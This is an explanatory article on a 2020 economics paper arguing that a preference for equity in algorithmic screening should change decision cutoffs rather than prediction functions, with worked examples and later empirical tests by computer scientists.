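# "An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness" by Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2020)

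## The paper, the decisions it studies and the fairness constraints it questions

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) is a five-page article by Ashesh Rambachan, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan about discrimination in decisions based on machine learning. Employers, banks, courts and hospitals increasingly choose among people using software that learns from past cases, and many people worry that it will repeat the discrimination in those cases. Research on this problem is called algorithmic fairness. Most of it has come from computer scientists, who usually ask what condition an algorithm must meet to count as fair and how to build one that meets it. The four authors instead locate fairness in the policymaker's aims. They argue that a policymaker should first say how much she values good results for each group, and then work out which algorithm and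 which decisions serve those aims.

"An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness" appeared in May 2020 in volume 110 of the American Economic Association's AEA Papers and Proceedings (pages 91 to 95). Rambachan was then at Harvard on a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. Ludwig and Mullainathan were at the University of Chicago, and Kleinberg is a computer scientist at Cornell. The article is partly a call to economists to join the debate. It argues that the open questions concern how discrimination shows up in data, how to decide under uncertainty and how to regulate, and that economists have long studied all three.

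The article is five pages long and contains no new theorem or data. Its results come from companion papers. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argued that a preference for fairness should not change how one estimates a prediction, and illustrated the point with college admissions. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), a working paper by the same four people who wrote this article, set out the formal model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, 2019) supplied the results on algorithms that learn from the choices of biased people.

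### Screening decisions

The article studies screening decisions, in which someone must choose one or more people from a larger pool and the right choice depends on a fact about them that nobody yet knows. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will return to court, and a lender wants to know who will repay. Medical testing and college admissions have the same structure. The article does not cover software that doesn't predict facts of this kind, such as language software that picks up human prejudices from the text it learns from.

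Hiring is the working paper's main example. An employer has a fixed number of posts and many applicants, and cares about how productive each applicant would be on the job. Productivity is the *outcome of interest*, written Y*. The employer cannot observe it before hiring anyone, and even for existing staff, the employer has only a substitute, such as performance reviews. The reviews are the *measured outcome*, written Ỹ. In a September 2020 version of the working paper, Rambachan and colleagues explain that they chose reviews because firms widely use them as a proxy for productivity and because the potential for bias is obvious.

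A learning procedure uses the résumés and reviews of past and present employees to produce a *prediction function*, f, which predicts an applicant's review from the characteristics on their résumé (W) and possibly their group (G). G is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. A *decision rule* then turns the predictions into job offers, usually with a cutoff. Two firms with the same prediction function can still hire different people if one sets its cutoff at 60 and the other at 70, or if one sets a lower cutoff for group 1. A policymaker can therefore intervene in either the prediction function or the decision rule. "An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness" disagrees with much of computer science about which of the two a concern for fairness should change.

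### Fairness as a constraint on the prediction function

Computer scientists have mostly chosen the prediction function. In slides from November 2020, Rambachan and colleagues condense the usual approach into one line:

min over f of (1/N) Σ L(Yᵢ*, Wᵢ; f), subject to f being "fair"

Here N is the number of past cases and L is a loss, a penalty that grows with the error of each prediction. Without the final condition, the procedure would simply return the function with the smallest average error. The condition first rules out every function that fails some chosen definition of fairness, and the procedure then returns the most accurate of those that remain. (The line has Y* in it, though a real employer would have to make do with Ỹ. The article's authors note that theoretical work in computer science often leaves the choice of measured outcome out of the model.)

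The simplest definition of fairness is *blinding*, which withholds group membership from the prediction function. Two applicants with identical résumés then get the same prediction whatever their group, so f(w, 0) = f(w, 1) for every résumé w. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because other entries often reveal the group. For example, a résumé that mentions a women's college reveals the applicant's sex even if the form has no box for it.

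*Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, requires the firm to hire the same share of each group. Write Ŷ = 1 when the firm hires an applicant and Ŷ = 0 when it does not. The condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1).

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed as an improvement, takes into account how applicants would turn out. Let Y = 1 stand for someone who would do the job well and Y = 0 for someone who would not. The firm must hire the same share of good workers from both groups, and also the same share of poor ones:

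Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

An invented example shows how much parity and equalized odds can differ. Each group has 100 applicants. In group 0, 60 would do the job well, and in group 1, 40 would. These shares are the groups' *base rates*.

| | Rule A, group 0 | Rule A, group 1 | Rule B, group 0 | Rule B, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers hired | 45 of 60 (75%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
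| Poor workers hired | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| All applicants hired | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Good workers among those hired | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 55 (82%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |

Rule A meets statistical parity but fails equalized odds, because a good worker from group 0 is less likely to be hired than a good worker from group 1. Rule B meets equalized odds but fails statistical parity. An employer with perfect foresight would hire exactly the 60 good workers in group 0 and the 40 in group 1, which would violate statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in statistical parity. They also object that a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it hired the same percentage of each.

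Many researchers also want scores to be *calibrated* within each group. For example, of the people given a 70% chance of being good workers, about 70% should turn out to be good workers. These definitions conflict when base rates differ. If a firm hires good workers at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for poor workers, the groups' overall hiring rates will still differ because their shares of good workers differ, unless the firm hires good and poor workers at the same rate. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibrated scores can have the same average for good workers in both groups, and the same average for poor workers in both groups, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

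The theorem explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Critics showed that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and defenders replied that it was equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. Both can be right. As *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains, an imperfect score can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

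The one-line formula simplifies the literature. The article cites Hardt and his co-authors as a canonical example of the constraint approach, but their method keeps the trained score and adjusts the cutoffs afterwards.

### Where a gap in predictions comes from

Suppose the software gives group 1 lower predictions on average than group 0. According to Rambachan and colleagues, computer scientists typically assume that the algorithm is at fault, whereas economists often begin with an accounting exercise and split the gap into parts. The article does this by writing the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error, Ỹ = Y* + ΔY. Let E stand for a true average and Ê for the algorithm's estimate of it. The estimation error for group g is the difference between them, ε̂(g) = Ê[Ỹ | G = g] − E[Ỹ | G = g]. Substitution gives the gap in predictions, Ê[Ỹ | G = 1] − Ê[Ỹ | G =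 0], as the sum of

- the difference in base rates, E[Y* | G = 1] − E[Y* | G = 0];
- the difference in measurement error, E[ΔY | G = 1] − E[ΔY | G = 0];
- the difference in estimation error, ε̂(1) − ε̂(0).

Suppose productivity runs from 0 to 100, and group 1 truly averages 50 while group 0 averages 54, a difference of −4. Managers' reviews understate group 1's average by 5 points and get group 0's average right, which adds −5 to the difference. The software was trained on data from few group 1 employees and predicts an average review for them that is 1 point too low, which adds another −1.

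| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average productivity | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| Average review | 45 | 54 | −9 |
| Average prediction | 44 | 54 | −10 |

Better data can remove 6 of the 10 points, but this takes two kinds of data. More records of group 1 employees would shrink the estimation error. They would not reduce the 5 points of measurement error, because with more reviews from the same managers the software would only reproduce the managers' understatement more exactly. To reduce that error, the firm needs a measure closer to productivity itself. The other 4 points would remain even with perfect data, and the authors suggest that closing them may take policies that act before anyone applies for the job.

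The split is hard to carry out. An employer can find the 1 point of estimation error by comparing predictions with a fresh, representative batch of reviews, but the other 9 points appear in its files as a single number. Dividing them into 4 and 5 requires independent knowledge of productivity, which the employer lacks, and the article offers no method for obtaining it. A gap of zero would not prove that the data are sound either, because biased reviews can cancel out a real difference in the opposite direction.

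A difference in base rates may also result from past injustice. In an appendix to the working paper, Rambachan and colleagues observe that income and credit history can differ between groups because of earlier discrimination by employers and lenders. Productivity may differ for the same reason. If firms have long kept group 1 out of apprenticeships, its members will arrive with less training, and some of the 4 points will be due to that exclusion. In the decomposition, this part of the gap comes from outside the algorithm. Whether the employer should accept it or make up for it is a separate question, which the authors leave to the policymaker's preferences.

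### What the constraint approach leaves out

The working paper lists three ingredients that economists consider central to policy analysis and that research on algorithmic fairness typically lacks. The five-page article does not include this list.

Requiring the prediction function f to be "fair" does not clearly state preferences over outcomes. For example, it does not specify how much output an employer should give up to hire ten more people from group 1. A function can also satisfy a fairness constraint and still leave the disadvantaged group worse off later, as Liu, Dean, Rolf, Simchowitz and Hardt showed for demographic parity in 2018. Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan start instead from a *social welfare function*, a formula that scores the results of decisions and can give extra weight to one group's outcomes. From it they derive a result they call equity irrelevance: a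 preference for equity changes the decision rule but not the prediction function.

Researchers also rarely describe policy tools other than constraints on the algorithm. In the hiring example, the employer could lower the cutoff for group 1, and a government could pay for training or require firms to disclose how their software works. Training could reduce the 4-point difference in productivity, which a constraint on the prediction function cannot do.

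The last omission concerns incentives, since most of the research assumes that whoever designs the algorithm wants what society wants. The authors acknowledge that some computer scientists, including Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, had already connected definitions of fairness with social welfare, but add that this work also tends to assume a benevolent planner in full control. Hiring software belongs to firms, some of which may prefer to keep group 1 out, and a regulator may not know which firms those are or which résumé entries really predict productivity.

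## Why a preference for equity changes the cutoff and not the prediction

In the working paper, Rambachan and colleagues at first set aside the incentives of private firms. They imagine that a *social planner*, a policymaker who wants what is best for society, trains the algorithm and makes the hiring decisions herself. A large government agency that hires its own staff comes close to this. The planner wants productive workers, and she would also like more of the benefits of hiring to go to the disadvantaged group. Rambachan and colleagues derive how her choices should differ from those of a planner who does not care about groups.

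### The welfare function

One formula expresses the planner's aims:

Welfare = Σ ψ_g · θ*(g, w) · t(g, w) · P(g, w)

The sum runs over both groups g and every possible set of characteristics w. Each term corresponds to a pile of applications from the same group with identical résumés.

- P(g, w) is the size of a pile, as a share of the whole population.
- θ*(g, w) is the average outcome of interest in that pile, E[Y* | G = g, W = w].
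- t(g, w) is the planner's decision, the probability (from 0 to 1) that she admits a person from that pile.
- ψ_g is the weight she gives to the outcomes of group g.

There is room for only a fraction C of the population, so the planner must keep Σ t(g, w) · P(g, w) at or below C.

If the social planner gives both groups' output equal weight, she cares only about total output. If the weights are ψ₀ = 1 and ψ₁ = 1.2, she counts each unit of output from group 1 as 1.2 units, so she would take a group 1 applicant who will produce 50 over a group 0 applicant who will produce less than 60. The weight therefore specifies how much output she will give up for equity, which a fairness constraint does not.

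The sum includes only people who are admitted, but in an appendix Rambachan and colleagues derive the same formula from the well-being of all applicants. They define Y* as the difference that admission makes to a person's own utility. No decision can change the utility each applicant would have without admission, so the planner can leave it out. They also suggest that the planner might use unequal weights because members of the disadvantaged group may be worse off to begin with.

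### From weights to cutoffs

Admitting someone from pile (g, w) adds their weighted value, ψ_g · θ*(g, w), to welfare. The size of the pile doesn't change this amount, because a pile twice as large adds twice as much welfare but also fills twice as many places. Suppose the planner has admitted a person with a weighted value of 0.5 and turned away a person with 0.6. Swapping them would raise welfare. She therefore maximizes welfare by ranking everyone by weighted value and admitting from the top until the places run out.

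Let τ be the weighted value at which they run out. A person gets in if ψ_g · θ*(g, w) > τ. Dividing both sides by the weight gives

θ*(g, w) > τ/ψ_g.

Each group has its own cutoff, τ/ψ_g, and any remaining places go to people exactly at the cutoff. The group with the larger weight ψ_g has the lower cutoff, provided outcomes are positive.

The planner does not know θ*(g, w) and has to estimate it. Since welfare is a weighted sum of these averages, her expected welfare depends only on her best estimate of each one, so she can use the estimates in place of the true values. The weights do not affect the estimates, a result called equity irrelevance. A planner with ψ₁ = 1 and a planner with ψ₁ = 3 who have the same data and beliefs will predict the same productivity for every applicant and will differ only in where they set the cutoffs.

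The planner therefore gives the learning procedure every characteristic she has, including group membership, and puts no fairness constraint on it. The proof does not require the groups to have equal base rates or similar résumés. It also covers weights that depend on more than group membership. For example, a planner who favors applicants from poor districts would set a separate cutoff for them and keep the same predictions.

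### Eight applicants for four places

Suppose the four applicants from group 0 have expected values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the four from group 1 have 0.8, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3. With equal weights, the planner admits the four applicants with the highest values, three from group 0 and one from group 1.

With a weight of 1.2, the values for group 1 become 0.96, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.36. The four highest weighted values are 0.96, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.66, so she admits two people from each group. The places run out at τ = 0.66, so the cutoff is 0.66 for group 0 and 0.66/1.2 = 0.55 for group 1. The group 1 applicant at 0.55 replaces the group 0 applicant at 0.6. She would admit the same four people with any weight between about 1.09 and 1.56.

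Now suppose the planner withholds group membership from the prediction function but still uses it to set the cutoffs. The function then swaps the scores of two members of group 1, so the 0.55 applicant gets 0.3 and the 0.3 applicant gets 0.55.

| | Values admitted, group 0 | Values admitted, group 1 | Total value | Welfare with ψ₁ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, accurate scores | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
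| Weight of 1.2, accurate scores | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.55 | 2.95 | 3.22 |
| Weight of 1.2, blinded scores | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.3 | 2.70 | 2.92 |

With the blinded scores, the planner still admits two from each group, so an inspector who counted only admissions by group would notice no change. But the total true value falls from 2.95 to 2.70. Welfare by the planner's own measure, which favors group 1, also falls, from 3.22 to 2.92, which is less than she would get from accurate scores and equal weights.

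A planner with equal weights would have lost nothing from the same mix-up, because she would have rejected both applicants either way. The planner who favors group 1 admits applicants further down that group's list, so she has more to lose from errors in its ranking.

### How blinding puts people in the wrong order

A planner who can set a separate cutoff for each group can correct for some prediction errors. If the blinded function scored everyone in group 1 exactly 0.1 too low and she knew it, she could lower that group's cutoff by 0.1 and admit the same people she would have admitted without the error. But if the function ranked people within the group in the wrong order, changing the cutoff would not correct the ranking.

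Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, describe a firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. A function without access to sex must treat ratings the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's future sales. With access to sex and enough data, the learning procedure can detect that ratings predict men's sales but not women's, and produce a function that ignores women's ratings.

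In that firm, the blinded function could still rank the women correctly among themselves, because they all have the same rating and differ only in past sales. If the managers had instead assigned women's ratings at random, the function would rank women partly by chance and could easily put the 0.3 applicant ahead of the 0.55 applicant. Rambachan and colleagues connect their result with earlier work by the economists Roland Fryer and Glenn Loury, who stressed that a good affirmative action policy needs accurate rankings within each group.

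### When the measured outcome is biased

The employer's files contain performance reviews (Ỹ), not productivity (Y*). The working paper's planner first predicts the reviews as accurately as she can, including their bias. She then uses her beliefs about how reviews relate to productivity to convert each predicted review into a prediction of productivity. The bias does not lead her to constrain the algorithm or give it up, though many people would see it as a reason to do so.

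Suppose again that managers understate the productivity of group 1 by 5 points out of 100, and that the planner believes this, so she adds 5 points to every prediction for group 1. If group 0 needs a productivity of 66 to get in and ψ₁ is 1.2, group 1 needs 66/1.2 = 55, which corresponds to a predicted review of 50. Of the 16 points between the two review cutoffs, 5 correct for the managers' bias and 11 come from the planner's preference for equity.

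Strictly speaking, the planner should use Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about productivity from the whole dataset. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the two-step method comes arbitrarily close to this as the data grow. The first step can use any *consistent* learning procedure, meaning one whose predictions converge on the true pattern of reviews.

In the first version of the working paper, from May 2020, Rambachan and colleagues describe the correction as a different threshold for the disadvantaged group. A different threshold is enough if the bias is the same for everyone in the group. If managers underrated only the mothers in group 1, the planner would have to rank mothers higher relative to the rest of the group, which a single group cutoff can't do. The formal result also covers this case, because the planner's beliefs about the bias can vary with an applicant's characteristics.

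The planner ignores the data only if she believes that the pattern of reviews carries no information about the pattern of productivity. Reviews are useful to her even if she thinks managers feel threatened by good workers and mark them down, because she can then read the ranking in reverse.

The theorem takes these beliefs as given, and reviews alone can't establish them. Suppose the weights are equal, and a group 1 applicant has a predicted review of 60 while a group 0 applicant has 62. A planner who believes the 5-point bias exists hires the group 1 applicant, and a planner who believes the reviews are fair hires the other. Equity irrelevance doesn't determine which planner is right. An outsider who saw only the review cutoffs of 66 and 50 also couldn't tell how much of the difference came from correcting for bias and how much came from a preference for equity.

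### The 2018 version and its evidence from college admissions

In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different planner, who values both the average outcome of the people she admits and the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. She may want to admit a group 1 applicant who would produce nothing, because she values the admission itself. In the 2020 model, admitting that applicant adds no value, however much weight the planner gives to group 1. The 2018 model also does not separate the measured outcome from the outcome of interest.

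Whatever mix of groups she wants, she does best by choosing the strongest applicants from each group. With the eight applicants above, the best class with one member of group 1 has an average value of 0.75. With two members the average is about 0.74, and with three it is about 0.68. She chooses among these classes according to how much she values diversity. Blinded scores leave her with worse options, because the average falls to about 0.68 with only two members of group 1, and accurate scores would let her admit three at that average.

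Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this effect in data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 (NELS), which followed a nationally representative sample of American eighth-graders into their twenties. The 2019 article gives the details. The sample had 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The researchers predicted whether a student's college grade point average would be below 2.75, as it was for 17.8% of the white students and 30.5% of the Black students. They based the predictions on high school data, including grades, scores on the survey's own tests, credits and extracurricular activities. They then simulated a college that admits half of these students, ranked by predicted performance.

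They compared three prediction functions. The race-blind function did not use race, and the race-aware function could use it as a predictor. The third used race only to adjust the other predictors beforehand, so that Black and white students had the same average grades and test scores. With each function, they ranked Black and white students on separate lists and varied how far down the Black list the college went. When 14% of the admitted class ended up with a GPA below 2.75, the class was 7% Black with the race-blind function, 11% with the adjusted predictors and 19% with the race-aware function.

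Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to misranking among Black students. They sorted these students into ten bins by predicted risk of low grades, once with the race-blind function and once with the race-aware one. Some students in the second-riskiest bin under the race-blind function were in the safest bin under the race-aware one. High school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The race-blind function must use one relationship for everyone, so it mostly fits the white students, who made up nine-tenths of the sample. A college that relied on it would turn away some strong Black applicants and admit weaker Black applicants instead.

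The direction of the result fits the theory, but the jump from 7% to 19% is a poor guide to what a real college would gain. The simulated college admits half of the 4,743 students, or about 2,370, and 19% of those is about 450. The whole sample has only 469 Black students, so a college using the race-aware function would admit nearly all of them, and their order on the list would hardly matter. The sample also includes only people who had already gone to college, whereas an admissions office has to judge everyone who applies.

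### What the result assumes

Rambachan and colleagues offer equity irrelevance partly as a baseline. Anyone who thinks that a concern for fairness should change the prediction function can ask which of the model's assumptions has to go. Four of them matter most:

- The training data are a random sample of the population that the planner screens. A lender that knows only whether its own past borrowers repaid does not have such a sample. A random sample may still contain few members of a minority group, which makes the predictions for them noisier, but the planner can do no better than use her best estimates.
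- Society agrees on the outcome of interest. In bail decisions, for example, people may disagree about whether anything matters besides a defendant's conduct before trial.
- The planner controls both the prediction function and the decision rule.
- She is free to use group membership in both.

The eight applicants show why the freedom to set separate cutoffs matters. If the law required a single cutoff, the planner could multiply group 1's scores by 1.2 and admit everyone at or above 0.66. She would admit the same four people, but her preference for equity would have changed the scores. American law restricts the freedom to set separate cutoffs. According to the 2019 article, courts were likely to be very uncomfortable with algorithms that explicitly consider race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

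The model also can't represent one moral objection. Its welfare function depends only on the results of decisions, but some people think it is wrong in itself to judge an applicant by race, even when doing so would admit more Black students with better grades. No choice of ψ₀ and ψ₁ can capture this preference, because it is about how the planner decides. Evidence that blinding reduces both equity and output lets these people see what they give up by following their principle, but they may still choose to follow it.

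## How computer scientists have tested and answered the claim

Much of the evidence on the article's claim comes from researchers who were not responding to it. Several of the most relevant papers appeared before 2020, and some later ones do not cite the article. Most direct responses have built on it. Rambachan and colleagues mention two from 2020 in the 2021 revision of their working paper. Viviano and Bradic use the welfare framework to look for the fairest decision rule among those that no other rule beats for every group, and Babii and co-authors develop methods for computing such rules under many different loss functions.

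Computer scientists have mostly tested the article's advice to pursue equity through the cutoffs. Its advice to state aims as preferences over outcomes needs different evidence.

### Earlier proofs that lead to the same cutoffs

Rambachan and colleagues credit similar results to earlier papers by Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), Menon and Williamson (2018), and Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*). In all three, computer scientists fix a fairness constraint and look for the most accurate rule that meets it. The rule they find has the same form as the planner's, with accurate scores and a separate cutoff for each group.

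Lipton and colleagues give a simple reason. Suppose a firm hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of being a good worker, and as a result hires men at a higher rate. The firm can narrow the gap by hiring more women or fewer men. It loses the least accuracy if it hires the women just below 50% and rejects the men just above it, which means lowering the cutoff for women and raising it for men.

According to Rambachan and colleagues, the difference is that these papers solve a constrained problem, while their planner can choose any rule and still chooses group cutoffs. The two approaches can admit different people. With four places for the eight applicants from the previous section, statistical parity requires two people from each group, and the best choice is the same four people that the planner with a weight of 1.2 admitted. Suppose next year's applicants from group 1 have values of 0.8,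 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and group 0 is unchanged. Parity still requires two people from group 1, however much value is lost, so the applicant at 0.3 displaces the one at 0.6. The planner counts 0.3 as 0.36, which is still less than 0.6, so she admits only one person from group 1. She would agree to the swap only if her weight were at least 2.

### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues mainly studied methods that try to satisfy parity with a group-blind function. The programmer uses sex during training to check for parity, but the finished function cannot use it. Lipton and colleagues invented data on 2,000 job candidates, in which past employers had hired based only on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

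They trained a function of this kind with a published method, and it made the two hiring rates nearly equal, partly by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have gotten under the old practice, because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with too little experience got jobs. With separate cutoffs, the firm could have reached the same hiring rates by taking the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

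The problem comes from combining parity with blinding. By the argument above, a parity constraint alone would have led to group cutoffs. When the function cannot use sex, it has to rely on other information in the file that predicts whether someone is a woman.

Lipton and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale with real applications. They took about 9,000 applicants to a master's program and changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections, to imitate past discrimination. The group-blind method turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose files looked more like men's. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, its maximum. Group cutoffs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point. The models were simple logistic regressions from 2017, but the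 proof that group cutoffs do at least as well applies to any model, provided the true probabilities are known.

### Cruz and Hardt's test of 11,000 models

Real models only estimate those probabilities, so the advice about cutoffs also needed a practical test. Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran a large one in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt had helped introduce *postprocessing*, which adjusts group cutoffs after training, in 2016. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it by altering the training data or procedure.

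Cruz and Hardt thought many of these comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually made postprocessing equalize error rates exactly but let rival methods leave a gap, which reduces accuracy less. They also often started from different models, so a better model could look like a better fairness method. To address this, Cruz and Hardt used *unprocessing*: they took a model trained under a fairness constraint and reset its group cutoffs for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were.

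Cruz and Hardt tested four standard kinds of model, alone and with five fairness methods. Not every method works with every model, which left 20 combinations. In each of 11 scenarios, they trained 50 versions of every combination with different settings, or 1,000 models per scenario. The scenarios came from six datasets, each with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Five datasets came from a US Census Bureau survey and covered income, employment, commuting, health coverage and moving house. Cruz and Hardt used each of these twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth dataset, used once, came from a national survey of medical care.

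In each scenario, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness. They then set its cutoff for each group to allow different gaps in error rates between groups, in steps of one percentage point. In all 11 scenarios, this model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within statistical error.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model came from a fairness method rather than an ordinary one. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may benefit from extra computation, since one of them takes about ten times as long to train. The result is consistent with equity irrelevance, because a planner who cared nothing for equity would choose the same model for its accuracy. But it counts against a blanket rule against using fairness methods in training.

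The test covers only data in tables, not images or text. Its goal is equal error rates, and Cruz and Hardt say they take no position on whether that goal is right. The goal can also conflict with welfare. To equalize error rates exactly, postprocessing may have to make some decisions at random for the groups whose outcomes the model predicts best. Rambachan and colleagues' planner would randomize only to break ties.

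There is less evidence for data that isn't in tables, such as images. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on fairness software, cites a benchmark on medical images in which fairness methods applied during training did not significantly improve on ordinary training. This result is a reason to doubt those methods, but it does not show that group cutoffs work better on images.

The field has not settled on Cruz and Hardt's conclusion either. According to the overview *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), training-time methods typically offer the best trade-off because they optimize accuracy and fairness together. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) compares seven methods, including group cutoffs, across 136 combinations of dataset and protected group. But it applies the cutoffs only to logistic regression, so it does not test Cruz and Hardt's advice to start from the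 most accurate model available.

### When a constraint during training does better

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, had already constructed cases in which postprocessing fails badly. Their team included Nathan Srebro, one of its inventors. One of their cases translates into hiring as follows. There are two groups of equal size. In the advantaged group 90% would do the job well, and in the disadvantaged group 10% would. In both groups, 80% of good workers and 20% of poor workers hold a certain certificate. The chances of being a good worker are then:

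| | With certificate | Without certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Disadvantaged group | 0.31 | 0.03 |

If the firm trains a function to give yes-or-no answers with as few mistakes as possible, the function ignores the certificate, accepts the whole advantaged group and rejects everyone else. It is wrong 10% of the time. The firm can't tell from those answers who holds a certificate, so it can adjust them to satisfy equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, and it is then wrong half the time. If it had hired on the certificate alone, it would have satisfied equalized odds and been wrong only 20% of the time.

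This is consistent with equity irrelevance, because the planner's prediction function returns the probabilities in the table. She hires exactly the certificate holders if she sets a cutoff of 0.8 for the advantaged group and 0.2 for the disadvantaged group.

Woodworth and colleagues also describe a case that is harder to dismiss. Suppose the function may use only one fact about each applicant, perhaps because the firm wants a simple scorecard. Group membership predicts better than the certificate, so the most accurate permitted function again uses group membership alone. If the planner can hire half the applicants and weights the groups equally, she loses nothing, because she would hire the whole advantaged group anyway. But if her weight on the disadvantaged group exceeds 2.25, she would rather hire its certificate holders (0.31) than the advantaged applicants without certificates (0.69).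 She then needs a function that uses the certificate, so her preference for equity does change the prediction function.

The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a learning procedure that converges on the true pattern, which a one-fact scorecard cannot do. Woodworth and colleagues point out that anyone learning from limited data has to restrict the function somehow. Cruz and Hardt reply that such failures did not appear in their datasets, probably because modern methods for tabular data already come close to the true probabilities. The theorem is therefore safer to apply to a large, flexible model than to a short scorecard.

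Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, defend constraints on different grounds, showing that a constraint can make a function more accurate when the training data are biased. Suppose half of the applicants in each group look promising on paper. Two-thirds of the promising applicants would do the job well, as would one-third of the others. But the firm's files are missing two of every three good workers from group 1. The promising people from group 1 who remain include only two good workers for every three poor ones, so a procedure that minimizes mistakes on these data rejects the entire group.

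The firm could be required to hire the same share of good workers from each group, a condition called *equal opportunity*. Since the files vanished at random, the correct rule, which hires everyone promising, still meets this condition in the damaged data. Rejecting all of group 1 would then force the firm to reject all the good workers in group 0 too. If group 0 is large enough, this causes more mistakes than it prevents, so the procedure returns the correct rule. Blum and Stangl prove a similar result for data in which good workers from group 1 are wrongly marked as poor.

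The missing files violate the theorem's assumption of a random sample, but the wrongly marked workers do not. In both cases, an employer interested only in accuracy would want the same constraint, so the case for it does not depend on a preference for equity. The constraint works because Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates and that the damage is random. A planner with those beliefs could correct the predictions afterwards. She would see that half of group 0's files but only a quarter of group 1's belong to good workers, infer that two-thirds of group 1's good workers are missing, and triple the odds for everyone in group 1. This would restore the promising applicants' odds to two good workers for each poor one.

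If the groups really differ, the constraint can lead to the wrong rule. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to many other kinds of data, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair to begin with.

Equity can also affect predictions through the choice of what data to collect. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, agrees that fairness should come after prediction, but observes that uncertainty pulls scores toward each group's average. Suppose a score captures half of the variation in ability, and the group averages are 60 and 50. Applicants with a true ability of 70 will score 65 on average in the first group and 60 in the second. If the lender gathers more information about the group with the lower average, so that the score captures 80% of the variation there, its applicants with an ability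 of 70 will score 66 on average. The theorem takes the data as given, but a planner who could buy more data would spend more on group 1 the more she valued its outcomes, and this would change her predictions.

### What constraints do to welfare

None of this shows that equal error rates or equal hiring rates are good goals. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of such goals using data on 18,000 American patients. Screening for diabetes is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. By that standard, doctors should screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to use a cutoff of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test that would help them, and some white patients would have a test that wasn't worthwhile.

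Equalizing the share of diabetics whom doctors miss leads to nearly the same cutoffs, 2.5% and 0.9%. In both cases the doctors keep an accurate prediction function and change only the cutoffs, as Rambachan and colleagues recommend, but pursuing these goals still harms both groups. Withholding race from the function also harms both groups, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would wrongly go without screening and about 9% of white patients would be screened unnecessarily.

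Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think that policymakers should look at the trade-off directly when resources are scarce. They simulated a city that has $10,000 for rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. The division of rides that most increases attendance gives Black residents about 30% of the rides and gets 730 more people to court. Giving them half of the rides gets 710 more people to court. A policymaker can then decide whether a more equal division is worth 20 more missed court dates.

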